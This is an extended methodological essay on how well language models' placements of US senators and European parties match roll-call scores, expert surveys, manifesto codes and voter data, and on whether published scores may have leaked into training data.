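Wu and colleagues' main Senate example of this problem is Bernie Sanders. ChatGPT's scale and a survey of political activists both put him and Elizabeth Warren at the liberal end, while DW-NOMINATE put Warren and Kamala Harris there. Wu and colleagues say that Sanders's occasional votes against the Democrats pull him towards the centre. They may overstate the difference between the two scales, since *Text-Based Ideal Points* (2020) reports that Sanders looks fairly moderate in a simpler, one-dimensional model of votes but is the third most extreme Democrat in DW-NOMINATE. The second dimension and the votes from other Congresses seem to help DW-NOMINATE place him further from the centre.

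The largest disagreements were about Republicans, who account for nine of the ten biggest differences in rank.

| Senator | Conservative rank, ChatGPT | Conservative rank, DW-NOMINATE |
|---|---|---|
| Mitch McConnell | 2 | 38 |
| Chuck Grassley | 8 | 48 |
| Lindsey Graham | 11 | 45 |

Protest voting doesn't obviously explain these gaps. Wu and colleagues point to the senators' public support for Donald Trump, his policies and his nominees. If they are right, ChatGPT's scale partly measures loyalty to Trump. Whether that is an error depends on the meaning of "conservative", which the prompt did not define.

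The activists' judgements come from an April 2021 survey by Hopkins and Noel, in which 1,110 activists compared pairs of senators. ChatGPT's scale correlated with the activists' at 0.941. It predicted their judgements better than DW-NOMINATE did, across the Senate and within each party. When Wu and colleagues added DW-NOMINATE to ChatGPT's scores, the predictions did not improve significantly.

This is good evidence that ChatGPT had learned the senators' reputations. It's weaker evidence that the reputations are correct, because ChatGPT and the activists could make the same mistake, just as a model and an expert panel could.

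When ChatGPT compares senators on gun control, it is evidently doing more than repeating a general left-right ranking. Wu and colleagues asked it which of two senators was more likely to support gun control, and built a scale from the answers. They then used the scale to predict how 45 Republicans voted on the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act of 2022, a vote held after GPT-3.5's training data ended. Senators who scored higher on the scale were significantly more likely to vote Yes, even after adjusting for DW-NOMINATE scores. The scale also put Sanders in the middle of the Democrats, which fits his cautious record on guns in a state with a hunting tradition.

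### Can a better voting model fix the scores?

Most models of voting assume that the probability of a Yes vote only rises or only falls from left to right. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2023), in *Ends Against the Middle*, drop this assumption. In their model, the probability of supporting a bill is highest near some point on the scale and can fall in both directions, so legislators on the left and the right can oppose the same bill. In early 2019, for example, Republicans opposed a spending bill because they wanted money for a border wall, and left-wing Democrats opposed it because they wanted larger cuts to border detention.

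Duck-Mayr and Montgomery applied the model to 438 members and 846 votes from the 2019–2021 House. It ranked Ocasio-Cortez, Omar, Pressley and Tlaib as the most liberal members, and it fitted the votes better than a standard model. Nearly 17% of the votes had a pattern that a standard model can't represent. NOMINATE can partly represent such patterns because exp(−d² / 2) flattens out at long distances, so a legislator far from both outcomes is almost indifferent between them. However, NOMINATE still didn't place Ocasio-Cortez on the left of her party.

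Fowler and Lewis (2026), in *Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress*, take a different approach and give each member of the majority party a personal protest rate, ρ. It applies only when at least 90% of the party votes Yes. If q is the probability that the member would vote No on ideological grounds, then:

P(No) = ρ + (1 − ρ) × q

The probability that a No was a protest is ρ / [ρ + (1 − ρ) × q]. If two members both have a protest rate of 2%, the result depends on q. When a member is so left-wing that q is only 0.1%, her No has a 95% chance of being a protest, so it has little effect on her estimated position. For a moderate with a q of 50%, the chance is only 4%, so the vote counts almost fully as evidence of moderation. The model can therefore treat Ocasio-Cortez differently from Jared Golden, a moderate Democrat who voted against wider background checks for gun buyers.

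A standard model ranked the Squad, a group of six outspoken progressive Democrats, between 56th and 187th most liberal in the House of 2021–2022. With the correction, all six ranked among the seven most liberal members. Yet Fowler and Lewis estimate that fewer than one in 500 votes since the late 1880s have been protests. They also tried the correction with NOMINATE's formula and found smaller changes, as expected, since that formula flattens at long distances.

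The corrected scores agreed better with a measure based on campaign donations in 20 of 21 Congresses. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on opinions of Ocasio-Cortez, although donations also partly follow reputation. Some results are harder to interpret. In the House of 1903–1904, the correction moves Edward Vreeland from 95th to second most conservative. Fowler and Lewis suggest he may have been protesting Speaker Joseph Cannon, but Vreeland later became Cannon's ally.

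A language model would probably get higher marks if it were graded against corrected scores instead of DW-NOMINATE, and for the Squad the higher marks would be justified. But the test would be somewhat circular, because both research teams cite their scores' match with the Squad's reputation as evidence for their methods, and a language model learns from descriptions of the same reputation.

### Votes that Congress never holds or records

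No scaling method can recover a disagreement that never comes to a vote. The majority party largely controls which bills reach the House floor, and Fowler and Lewis note that the minority has little opportunity to advance its agenda. Leaders can also avoid votes that would split their party. Voteview attributes part of Ocasio-Cortez's moderate score to the shortage of votes that divide the Democratic left from the party's moderates. According to Wu and colleagues, most Congresses hold no votes on gun control, so two senators with very different views on guns can have identical voting records.

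In the Senate, only roll-call votes show how each member voted, as *Collective contributions to polarized voting* (2025) explains. Researchers usually drop the most lopsided roll calls, which contain little information about members' relative positions. *Euclidean Ideal Point Estimation From Roll-Call Data via Distance-Based Bipartite Network Models* (2025) did so for the House of 2023–2024 and kept 1,225 votes. Dropping them is sensible for ranking members, but it makes the scores a poor guide to how often the parties agree. Even among recorded votes in the Senate of 2021–2022, 27% had bipartisan support.

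Party discipline is a bigger problem for roll-call scores in parliamentary systems. If all members of a party vote together, their votes don't show how they differ from one another, and may not show much about the party either. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery cite Spirling and McLean's argument that opposition parties in Westminster systems vote strategically against nearly everything the government proposes. A left-wing and a right-wing opposition party could then look alike, because the main pattern in the votes is government against opposition.

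t'Serstevens, Cerina and Peper (2025), in *Affective Polarization Amongst Swedish Politicians*, applied DW-NOMINATE to ten years of votes in the Swedish parliament. They wanted to know whether more extreme politicians attack other parties more often on Twitter. They found this pattern when they measured ideology with Chapel Hill scores or GPT-4o's ratings, but not with DW-NOMINATE, and they blame the method's limits in a multiparty parliament. They may well be right, but a measure isn't wrong just because it fails to confirm a hypothesis. A direct comparison of the three sets of scores would be more informative.

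Wu and colleagues suggest using pairwise comparisons where party discipline makes votes uninformative, but warn that a language model may know too little about ordinary members of parliament. Researchers also have the least data for checking the model's answers about these members.

### Party votes in three parliaments

Researchers can avoid the scaling assumptions by using votes only as a record of what each party did. Chen's January 2026 benchmark does this for three parliaments.

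| Parliament | Motions | Period | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2,701 | 2022–2024 | 15 |
| Norway | 10,584 | 2018–2024 | 9 |
| Spain | 2,480 | 2016–2025 | 10 |

The dataset codes a vote in favour as 1 and a vote against as −1, with 0 for abstentions in Spain. Chen took each Spanish party's majority position from more than 270,000 individual votes. The language models read only each motion's proposed action, without the supporting arguments, and answered "for" or "against". *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) used a similar design with 1,221 votes in the United States Congress. Both studies measure political leaning, but the party votes could also be used to score a test of what models know.

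Even this record contains judgement calls. Two Dutch parties, GroenLinks and the Labour Party, merged during the period, and Chen codes their vote as 0 where they had disagreed. Another party, NSC, was founded partway through, so the dataset uses the earlier votes of its leader, Pieter Omtzigt. The historically correct answer that NSC cast no vote on a 2022 motion would therefore count as an error against the dataset.

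Chen then converts the votes into positions on two Chapel Hill scales, one for economics and one for social and cultural issues. The conversion is a weighted sum of a party's votes:

position = a + b₁v₁ + b₂v₂ + … + bₙvₙ

Here v₁ to vₙ are the votes on n motions, and the weights b₁ to bₙ show how far each vote moves the position. Partial least squares, a statistical method, sets the weights using voting patterns that vary with the experts' scores. To test the result, Chen left out one party at a time and predicted its scores from its votes. The votes accounted for 81% to 97% of the variation in the expert scores. So party votes and expert ratings largely agree in these countries, although the experts may have had the votes in mind when they rated the parties.

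The weights come only from parties, but Chen also applies them to the language models' votes. This assumes that a vote means the same thing whoever casts it. A governing party may vote against a motion it likes because its coalition partners object, but a language model has no coalition partners. The models may also combine votes in ways that no party does, and nine to 15 parties provide little evidence of where to place such a combination.

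In the Dutch results, the models agreed most often with left-wing and progressive parties, several of which score about 1 or 2 on the cultural scale, where low numbers are progressive. But the conversion formula put the models at about 5 or 6. Their answers may reflect a real mixture of progressive and traditional positions, or some may have been erratic, since votes that follow no party's pattern could easily produce a score near the middle. Running random votes through the same formula would show how much of the result erratic answers could explain.

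A knowledge test wouldn't need the conversion, but the researchers would still have to leave out some votes. Chumacero found that a vote on a numbered amendment can divide members sharply even though the record contains no description of what the amendment would do. A wrong answer about such a vote wouldn't necessarily mean that a model lacked knowledge of the party's politics.

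## European parties against three sources that disagree

Votes in national parliaments cannot show whether a Greek party is to the left of a Danish one, because the two never vote on the same motion. Expert surveys, coded manifestos and voter surveys each cover many countries on one scale. *Mapping (A)Ideology* (Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested what OpenAI's GPT-3.5 knew about European parties against all three. The model agreed most with the experts and least with the manifestos. It had the same task each time, so much of the difference must come from the sources and from the parties each one covers.

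### One task, three marks

The study covers the nine European Parliament elections from 1979 to 2019. For each election, Di Leo and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the names of two parties in their original languages, their countries and the year, and asked which party was more right-wing. They did this for every pair of parties, including pairs from different countries. They asked each question seven times, kept the most common answer, and turned the choices into a left-right scale with the Bradley-Terry model, as in the Senate study.

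The expert reference was the Chapel Hill survey, extended back to 1984 with older expert data. The manifesto reference was RILE, and the voter reference was the True European Voter dataset, which pools national surveys in which ordinary people say where parties stand. In 2009, GPT-3.5's scale correlated with the experts at 0.78, with voters at 0.58 and with the manifestos at 0.44. The correlation with experts stayed between 0.75 and 0.81 over four decades. The correlation with voters ranged from 0.58 to 0.84, but it rests on far fewer parties, only 17 in 1979.

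The model's answers were very stable when Di Leo and colleagues repeated the same question, but less so when they changed it. In the supplement, *Online Appendix for Mapping (A)Ideology*, they also asked which party was more left-wing. The answers should have been a mirror image of the first set, yet the two scales correlated at only 0.78 to 0.92, depending on the year and the set of parties. Giving the model four correct answers from the Chapel Hill survey as examples lowered its correlation with the experts, from 0.78 to 0.44 in 2009.

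The supplement repeats the test with later models. In October 2026, *JEV versus LLMs* repeated it on all 347,801 pairs with three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, and JEV, a commercial model that gives a probability for each answer on a fixed list instead of writing text. The table shows the average of each model's yearly correlations from 1984 onwards.

| Model | Experts | Voters | Manifestos |
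|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1, large version (70B) | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1, small version (8B) | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| JEV | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.47 |

All eight models' answers match the experts most closely and the manifestos least. The newest models don't score highest. GPT-6 Luna scores lower than GPT-4o, probably because it is a low-cost model and answered without a reasoning step. The replication did not include the strongest models of 2026, so it can't show how closely a model can now match the experts.

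The correlations with the manifestos also vary much less between models than the correlations with the experts. Going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o raises the correlation with the experts by 0.14, but the correlation with the manifestos by only about 0.04.

### What the references allow

If expert and manifesto scores correlate at 0.60, a model that reproduced the expert scores exactly would correlate at 1.00 with the experts and 0.60 with the manifestos. Any change that brought it closer to the manifestos would lower its correlation with the experts.

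A model that agrees less than perfectly with the experts has more freedom. Let a be its correlation with the experts, and c the correlation between experts and manifestos. Its correlation with the manifestos, b, must then lie in this range:

b = a × c ± √[(1 − a²) × (1 − c²)]

With a at 0.90 and c at 0.60, this gives 0.54 ± √(0.19 × 0.64), or 0.54 ± 0.35, so the model's manifesto mark can be anything from 0.19 to 0.89. The top of the range is easy to reach in principle, because the average of the two references, once they are on a common scale, correlates with each at 0.89. At the bottom, the model departs from the experts in exactly the opposite direction from the manifestos. In the middle, at 0.54, its departures from the experts are unrelated to the manifestos.

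The real models are very close to the middle. Experts and manifestos correlated at 0.63 on average over the eight elections from 1984 to 2019. Multiplying each model's expert correlation by 0.63 predicts a manifesto correlation of 0.49 for GPT-3.5 (actual 0.52), 0.57 for GPT-4o (actual 0.56), 0.41 for the small Llama (actual 0.41) and 0.53 for GPT-6 Luna (actual 0.56). The prediction is within about 0.03 of the actual figure for all eight models.

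This is only a rough check, since the expert and manifesto comparisons cover different parties. Di Leo and colleagues also ran a regression on 873 cases in which a party had both an expert score and a manifesto (RILE) score for the same election. Expert scores, together with country and year, accounted for 72.4% of the variation in GPT-3.5's scale. Adding the manifesto scores raised this to 72.9%. So GPT-3.5's scale reflected very little of the manifesto scores beyond what the expert scores already contain.

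A benchmark that used only RILE would score GPT-4o at 0.56 and the experts' own ratings at about 0.63. Most of GPT-4o's shortfall from 1.00 comes from disagreement between political scientists' datasets, and knowing more about how experts view parties would not remove it.

### How well the references agree

The supplement also gives the correlations between the references themselves, for parties that each pair of sources has in common.

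| Election year | Experts and manifestos | Experts and voters | Manifestos and voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| 1989 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| 1994 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| 1999 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| 2004 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 2009 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| 2014 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| 2019 | 0.73 | No data | No data |

Experts and voters nearly always agree, but the manifestos match either group only moderately. Other studies find somewhat better agreement. *A Problem with Empirical Studies of Party Policy Shifts*, by Adams, Bernardi and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.77 between experts and manifestos across 149 cases from 1999 to 2014 in which experts, voters and manifesto coders had all placed the party. These parties are presumably better known than the average party in Di Leo and colleagues' data. On European integration, Adams and colleagues found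 that the three sources agreed with one another about equally well, with pairwise correlations between 0.70 and 0.77 for European elections.

All three columns in the table dip in 2009. GPT-3.5's results by region for that year help to explain why.

| Region | Experts | Voters | Manifestos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western and Northern Europe | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Southern Europe | 0.83 | 0.77 | −0.11 |
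| Central and Eastern Europe | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.23 |

The negative figure for Southern Europe comes from two Greek parties. The Manifesto Project's data give the Communist Party of Greece a RILE score of +70.59 and the Coalition of the Radical Left +21.43, which would put both on the right. Without them, the correlation is 0.55. Di Leo and colleagues suspect a typing mistake. The documents may also have been very short, since 70.59% is 12/17 and 21.43% is 3/14, and a text of several hundred statements seldom produces such simple fractions. Either way, a model that correctly placed the Greek communists on the far left would get a lower score.

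The voter data have similar problems. On a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right), the radical right Austrian Freedom Party scores 0.32 and the Swiss Greens score 0.68. Voters are unlikely to see these parties that way, and an accidentally reversed scale would produce such numbers. This probably explains much of the voters' low agreement with both the experts and the model in 2009.

In other cases the model is more likely to be wrong. Experts rated the Galician Nationalist Bloc, a party in north-western Spain, at 2.4 out of 10, clearly on the left. GPT-3.5 placed it right of centre, perhaps because it had only the party's name, which contains the word "nationalist". It also placed Finland's Swedish People's Party well to the left, though the experts rated that party 6.8.

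The low figure for Central and Eastern Europe is harder to dismiss, because removing the two worst cases raises it only from 0.23 to 0.31. It may be low because RILE adds economic and cultural statements together. Parties that promise generous welfare and defend traditional morality are common in the region, and they collect points on both sides and end up near the centre. Voters, experts and the model may all give one side more weight when classifying such a party as left or right.

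### Asking the politicians

Experts and voters could agree because both are right or because both have absorbed the same public image of the parties. A source closer to the parties would help show which. Ecker, Jenny and colleagues (2021), in *How and why party position estimates from manifestos, expert, and party elite surveys diverge*, used surveys of about 1,400 members of parliament in 2007 and 1,100 in 2009. The members placed themselves on scales for left-right position and European integration. The researchers averaged the answers for each party and compared the averages for 131 parties in 17 EU countries with the Chapel Hill ratings and with manifesto scores.

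On left and right, the politicians' answers were closer to the experts' placements than to the manifestos. On European integration, neither source was clearly closer to the politicians' answers. Like the Chapel Hill team, Ecker and colleagues rely on cross-validation, so they treat a source as suspect if it differs from the other two. They don't take the politicians' answers as the truth, because those who reply may not be typical of their party, and radical members may be less willing to take part.

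They also found that manifesto scores pull parties towards the centre, as coding mistakes would. The bias remained when a substitute document, such as a leader's speech, replaced the manifesto. But shrinking every score by the same proportion doesn't lower a correlation, so this bias alone can't explain the poor match with experts. The manifesto scores must also put some parties in a different order than the experts do.

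When parties come out in the wrong order, the cause may be the coding scheme rather than the manifestos. *Why automated coding of party positions from manifestos may produce misleading conclusions* (Ruedin, 2017) describes a comparison of several ways to measure positions on immigration, based on 283 manifestos from seven western European countries. When coders used a scheme designed for immigration, their results agreed well with expert surveys, whether they coded every sentence or filled in one checklist for the whole document. The checklist took 10% to 20% as long as coding every sentence.

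The Manifesto Project's older categories did much worse because, before 2014, they mixed immigration with other subjects. They matched the experts less closely than a deliberately crude measure that ignored what parties said about immigration and assumed that parties that wrote more about it were more hostile to it. The manifestos evidently contained the parties' positions, so a model that had learned those positions could still have failed a test based on the old categories.

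### Four formulas for the same manifestos

Even when researchers use the same coding, they have to decide how to combine the categories into one left-right score. Di Leo and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's scale for 2009 with the scores that four formulas produce from the Manifesto Project's data.

| Formula | Correlation with GPT-3.5 | Correlation with RILE |
|---|---|---|
| RILE | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Logarithm of right to left statements (Lowe and colleagues) | 0.44 | 0.97 |
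| "Regression" index (Franzmann and Kaiser) | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| "Vanilla" index (Gabel and Huber) | −0.01 | 0.28 |

RILE and the logarithmic formula use nearly the same lists of left and right categories, so it makes little difference which one a researcher chooses. The other two methods don't start from those lists. Gabel and Huber look for the single dimension that best summarises all the categories, whatever they are about. Franzmann and Kaiser separate issues on which parties take opposing sides from valence issues, such as clean government, which every party claims to support. Leaving valence statements out should make the score more accurate, because they show little about whether a party is left or right.

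The model's correlation therefore ranges from about zero to 0.69, depending on the formula. Di Leo and colleagues describe the best result as almost as high as the correlation with experts, although that correlation is 0.78. GPT-3.5's scores correlate more closely with the Franzmann-Kaiser index than RILE scores do, even though RILE and the index use the same coded sentences.

Closer agreement with a source that played no part in the test, such as the politicians' own placements, would be a better reason to adopt the Franzmann-Kaiser index as the answer key than the models' good performance on it. Choosing the index for that performance would be a mistake because it would bias the test in the models' favour.

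### Measuring change

Many users want to know whether a party has moved, and the references barely agree on this. Adams and colleagues compared parties' shifts between elections as measured by experts, voters and manifestos. For the 94 left-right shifts that all three sources covered, the highest correlation between any two sources was 0.18. For 184 shifts on European integration, the highest was 0.08. None of the correlations was statistically significant, although the same sources agreed well about where parties stood in any given year.

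The explanation is that parties differ a lot from one another but move little between elections. Suppose that parties' true positions have a variance of 4, that each of two sources adds a random error with a variance of 0.4, and that true movement between two elections has a variance of 0.1. The sources' scores for a single year would correlate at:

4 / (4 + 0.4) = 0.91

A measured shift is the difference between two scores, so it contains two errors. The correlation between the two sources' measured shifts would be:

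0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.4) = 0.11

Both sources measure party positions very well in a single year but are almost useless for measuring change. If researchers waited until true movement had a variance of 0.8, the correlation would rise to 0.8 / 1.6, or 0.50. Adams and colleagues suggest using longer periods for this reason, but that leaves fewer shifts to study. The calculation also assumes that each source's errors are independent from one measurement to the next. If experts always place a party one point too far right, the error cancels out and they can still record its movement correctly.

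Di Leo and colleagues found that changes in GPT-3.5's scores were mostly unrelated to changes in any of the three references. The scores didn't reliably show even the direction in which a party had moved. Changes in the manifesto and voter scores also mostly failed to match changes in the expert ratings, so the model did no better or worse than the existing measures.

The test may have been harder than it needed to be. The researchers rebuilt the model's scale for every election from a different set of parties, so a party's score could change because its opponents had changed. According to *JEV versus LLMs*, most of the expert values for 1989 were interpolated between surveys, so some of the expert "shifts" were not based on a rating of that year.

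The replication doesn't repeat the test of party movement, but it includes a related test of whether models can reproduce expert ratings of democratic institutions in 171 countries in 2023. GPT-6 Luna matched 52% of the ratings exactly, but only 38% of those that had changed since the year before. We would expect this from a model that relies on a country's long-standing reputation. However, some of the changes were probably noise in the expert ratings, which no model could have predicted.

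If a model misjudges how a party has moved, that is therefore weak evidence of ignorance. To test models fairly, researchers would have to pick parties whose positions have shifted by a large and undisputed amount, instead of scoring every small shift in a dataset.

### What newspapers report

Newspapers are a fourth source, and probably closer to what language models learn from. *Measuring party positions and issue salience with mass media and manifesto data* (Gessler and Hutter, 2026) introduces PolDem, a dataset based on newspaper articles from 111 national election campaigns in 15 European countries. The paper compares PolDem with the Manifesto Project's data on economic issues, cultural issues, European integration, and political issues such as democracy and corruption.

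The two sources agreed strongly on parties' positions, except on political issues such as corruption. That exception makes sense, since no party campaigns in favour of corruption, and a newspaper may report accusations that a manifesto leaves out. The sources differed significantly on salience, especially for less prominent, non-economic issues, for niche parties and in less polarised settings. Tresch, in *Party Competition seen through Different Lenses*, cites an earlier comparison of media, manifesto and expert data whose overall result was the same, with agreement on positions but not on salience.

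This makes it less likely that the models' low manifesto marks come from parties saying different things in their manifestos and in the press. Gessler and Hutter compared positions within broad subject areas, whereas RILE combines all subjects into one number. Along with the results on immigration and on formulas, this suggests that much of the problem comes from how RILE combines the codes.

The newspaper results are a problem for anyone using manifesto codes as an answer key for salience. A model that had learned party priorities from campaign coverage would often be wrong about how much of a manifesto each issue fills. Some of the errors Attia and Chudziak found in Japan and South Korea may be of this kind, although newspapers there could cover campaigns differently from European ones.

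### Better key or shared reputation?

There is a good case for preferring experts to RILE on general left-right placement. Voters and politicians agree more closely with experts, whose ratings don't put Greek communists on the right and can consider what parties do as well as what they write. Experts can also recognise an unpopular position that a manifesto hides, as many manifestos seem to do on decentralisation. Di Leo and colleagues conclude that AI can become a valid substitute for expert-based measures and cover many more countries and years.

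But they also offer a less flattering interpretation, that GPT-3.5 captures the "reputational, rather than policy-based, aspect of party positioning" and that the experts' ratings may reflect similar biases. A model that knows only parties' names has little besides their reputations to go on. One of the paper's tests fits this interpretation. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, yet for parties in later elections its scale still correlated with RILE at about 0.5, roughly as well as before. The model can't have read those manifestos, but a party's reputation from earlier years evidently predicts its next manifesto about as well as it predicted the old ones.

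The politicians' answers are better evidence than agreement among experts, voters and models, because members of parliament were describing their own views. Their answers support the experts on left-right position but support neither side on Europe, so the case for experts is weaker there. A model's high score against expert ratings on one subject therefore shouldn't be generalized to another.

Parties move slowly, so their reputations are often accurate. Researchers can therefore tell whether a model and experts agree because of a party's actual positions or because of its reputation only when the party has recently changed course. If a party had clearly reversed its economic policy, for example, a researcher could ask a model about it before and after the reversal, and compare the answers with expert ratings and with the party's bills and budgets. If the model and the experts both lagged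 behind the bills and budgets, their agreement would reflect a shared reputation.

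## Whether models have already seen the published scores

A model can match an expert survey because it has learned the parties' reputations or because it has seen the survey's results. The Chapel Hill ratings are free to download, and developers train language models on large collections of web pages. A test is contaminated if those pages include the published scores or close restatements of them.

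A few leaked values would do little harm. Suppose that a model has memorised the exact scores of a share m of the parties, and that its answers for the other parties correlate with the experts at r. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the overall correlation is:

m + (1 − m) × r

If the correlation would be 0.70 without memorisation, memorising a fifth of the scores raises it only to 0.76. The model would have to memorise two-thirds of them to reach 0.90. But a single file contains every score, so extensive leakage is plausible.

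### Data files, restated scores and ordinary writing

A model could have seen the scores in the data file itself, which is a long table of party codes and numbers, or in text that restates them, such as a journal article with a table of party positions or an encyclopedia entry that cites a rating. It can also learn where parties stand from ordinary political writing that never mentions a survey. Wu argues that questions about named politicians mostly measure what a model has learned from such writing, and that the answers are closer to public perceptions than to behaviour.

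Training data contains a lot of ordinary political writing. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled English documents from the collections used to train three families of open models. On average, 5.4% of the documents used for the main stage of training leaned recognisably left or right. In a collection of three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), that would be very roughly 160 billion. The figure excludes neutral news reports, which probably contain much of what a model learns about parties.

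Which of these sources spoils a test depends on the task:

| Source of the model's information | Recall task | Reading task |
|---|---|---|
| The data file | Spoils most uses | Spoils it |
| Restated scores | Spoils most uses | Spoils it |
| Ordinary political writing | Is what the task tests | Spoils it |

Memorised scores are a problem for Di Leo and colleagues, who hope to use models for countries and years that no survey covers, because a model would have no scores to recall there. A model that has memorised the experts' scores is also useless as a check on the experts, since it would repeat their mistakes. In a recall task, memorisation doesn't matter to a voter who only wants a correct answer.

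A reading task is stricter because the score should depend only on the text. If a party has just reversed its policy on Europe, a model that relies on the party's reputation will misread the new manifesto, even if it has never seen an expert survey.

### Searching ten years of web pages

Di Leo and colleagues looked for the data files in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train models. They searched the index of 103 releases for links to data files and PDFs from the projects behind their reference datasets. The table counts the successful downloads they list and may count the same file more than once.

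| Dataset | Data files | PDFs |
|---|---|---|
| Chapel Hill survey | 51 | 75 |
| Manifesto Project | 8 | 198 |
| True European Voter | 0 | 0 |

They conclude that the risk of contamination is minimal, because most of the links led to codebooks and other documentation. But their account of the data files is inconsistent. They write that the 51 Chapel Hill files contained mostly metadata, and later that every link of this type was redirected or inaccessible. The files have the extension that the statistics program Stata uses for datasets, so they are worth opening again. Even if they contain the scores, a model may not have learned much from them, since Stata's binary format turns into gibberish when a program reads it as text.

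The search also has larger gaps. Di Leo and colleagues' example script covers only the Manifesto Project's own website. If they searched for the other datasets in the same way, they would have missed copies in replication archives and on course pages. They also deliberately left out ordinary web pages, so the search doesn't cover restated scores.

Most developers don't disclose what else they train on. OLMo, an open model, is an exception, and about 78% of its training text comes from Common Crawl. But it didn't follow the instructions in the party comparisons, so it didn't produce a scale to compare with the experts'.

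In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) had small open models sort manifesto sentences into the Manifesto Project's categories. They think the models probably haven't seen the project's code for each sentence, because the manifestos and codebook are public but the project provides the codes only through an interface that requires registration. They still consider this the riskiest of their three datasets. The models also did worst on it, with Mistral-7B getting an F1 score of only 0.15 out of 1.

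This is reasonable evidence that those models hadn't memorised the codes, but anyone who has registered can repost the data, and Benoit's lecture slides already reproduce a New Zealand passage with its official codes. The registration argument also applies only to tests that use codes for individual sentences. Attia and Chudziak's answer key for Japan and South Korea uses each party's percentages, which researchers can copy into a paper or a spreadsheet without the coded sentences.

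### Scores published after training

A model can't have memorised a score that didn't exist when its training ended. When Di Leo and colleagues ran their test on elections held after GPT-3.5's training cutoff, the correlation with manifesto scores was about 0.5, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for earlier elections.

The drop could mean that GPT-3.5 had seen some of the older scores. It could equally come from a lack of news about the later elections in its training data, or from a different mix of countries. The more important limitation is that the test used only manifestos, because the expert and voter surveys did not yet cover the later elections. The test therefore couldn't check the high correlations with expert scores, which are the ones contamination might explain.

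The 2024 Chapel Hill wave allows a better test. GPT-4o's training data end in October 2023 and Llama 3.1's in December 2023, too early for either to include the 2024 ratings. Corti and Siraj have compared models with this wave. Their version of GPT-4o is dated 20 November 2024, the day the survey closed in western Europe. Their version of Claude is from September 2025 and could have been trained on the results. If Claude matched the experts' ranking much better than GPT-4o did, contamination would be one possible reason, though the comparison would have to allow for how few sentences GPT-4o judged to be on topic.

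A new wave doesn't remove the problem entirely, because parties move slowly. Take the figures from the earlier example of measuring change, with a variance of 4 for true positions, 0.4 for the error in each survey and 0.1 for movement between surveys. A model that had memorised the old wave exactly would correlate with the new one at:

4 / √[(4 + 0.4) × (4 + 0.1 + 0.4)] = 0.90

A model that repeated the previous wave's scores would get an excellent mark on a new wave without knowing anything about the years in between. The most informative cases are therefore parties founded since the previous wave, parties that have clearly changed course, and questions new to the survey.

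The same weakness affects a large test of democracy ratings. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (Weidmann, Faulborn and García, 2025) asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 to rate political institutions in 171 countries for the year 2023, using 54 questions from V-Dem, a project that collects ratings from country experts. V-Dem released its 2023 ratings after both models' training data ended. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.64 with the experts' ratings, and Llama's had an average correlation of 0.50.

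As Weidmann and colleagues say, the release date rules out contamination with the 2023 ratings, but V-Dem publishes every year, and the models could have seen the 2022 ratings for the same countries. The models' errors are better evidence against copying. GPT-4o rated about 80% of countries as less democratic than the experts did, while Llama rated 97% as more democratic. If both models had recalled the published values, their errors wouldn't run so consistently in opposite directions.

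Tests of this kind also become less reliable as the published scores get older, because newer models may have been trained on them. *JEV versus LLMs* repeated the V-Dem test in autumn 2026, more than two years after the 2023 ratings became public. JEV did better than GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 had, but its developer doesn't publish its training data, so we can't tell whether JEV is better at judging institutions or was trained on the ratings.

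Two studies on other subjects compared old and new cases directly. In one, *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), models voted on Swiss referendum questions, and GPT-5.4 agreed with the actual result 97.9% of the time. The researchers worried that it was remembering the results, so they compared referendums held before and after the release of six models with known release dates. The models agreed with the public about equally often in both periods, and none of the differences were significant. But a model needed only eight later referendums to be included, which is too few to detect a moderate drop. Models are also released after their training ends, so some referendums held before release may have been new to them.

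*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) tested whether models were relying on memorised voter files when they inferred American voters' ethnicity from their names. The study included Alabama, where the file costs about $37,000, and South Carolina, which restricts access. Nobody had posted either file online, but in both states the models still outperformed a standard method based on surnames and neighbourhoods. They were also about as accurate for people who registered to vote after the training cutoff as for those who registered before it. A similar test for parties would compare a model's accuracy on openly available ratings with its accuracy on ratings that a survey team had never released.

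### Removing the party's name

Benoit and colleagues needed to show that their models' scores came from the manifesto text, not from memorized information about the parties. In one test, they removed party names from GPT-4o's summaries and had GPT-4o score the summaries again. The new scores correlated with the originals at 0.99.

The correlation of 0.99 is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the summaries were unchanged. The team could detect and remove a name in only 1,412 of the 2,892 summaries, but the correlation covers 2,298 pairs of scores, so at least 886 pairs (39%) compare a summary with an unchanged copy of itself. If those pairs agreed perfectly, the formula for partly memorised scores gives a correlation of roughly (0.99 − 0.39) / 0.61, or 0.98, for the changed pairs. That is still very high, so the names evidently made little difference at the scoring stage.

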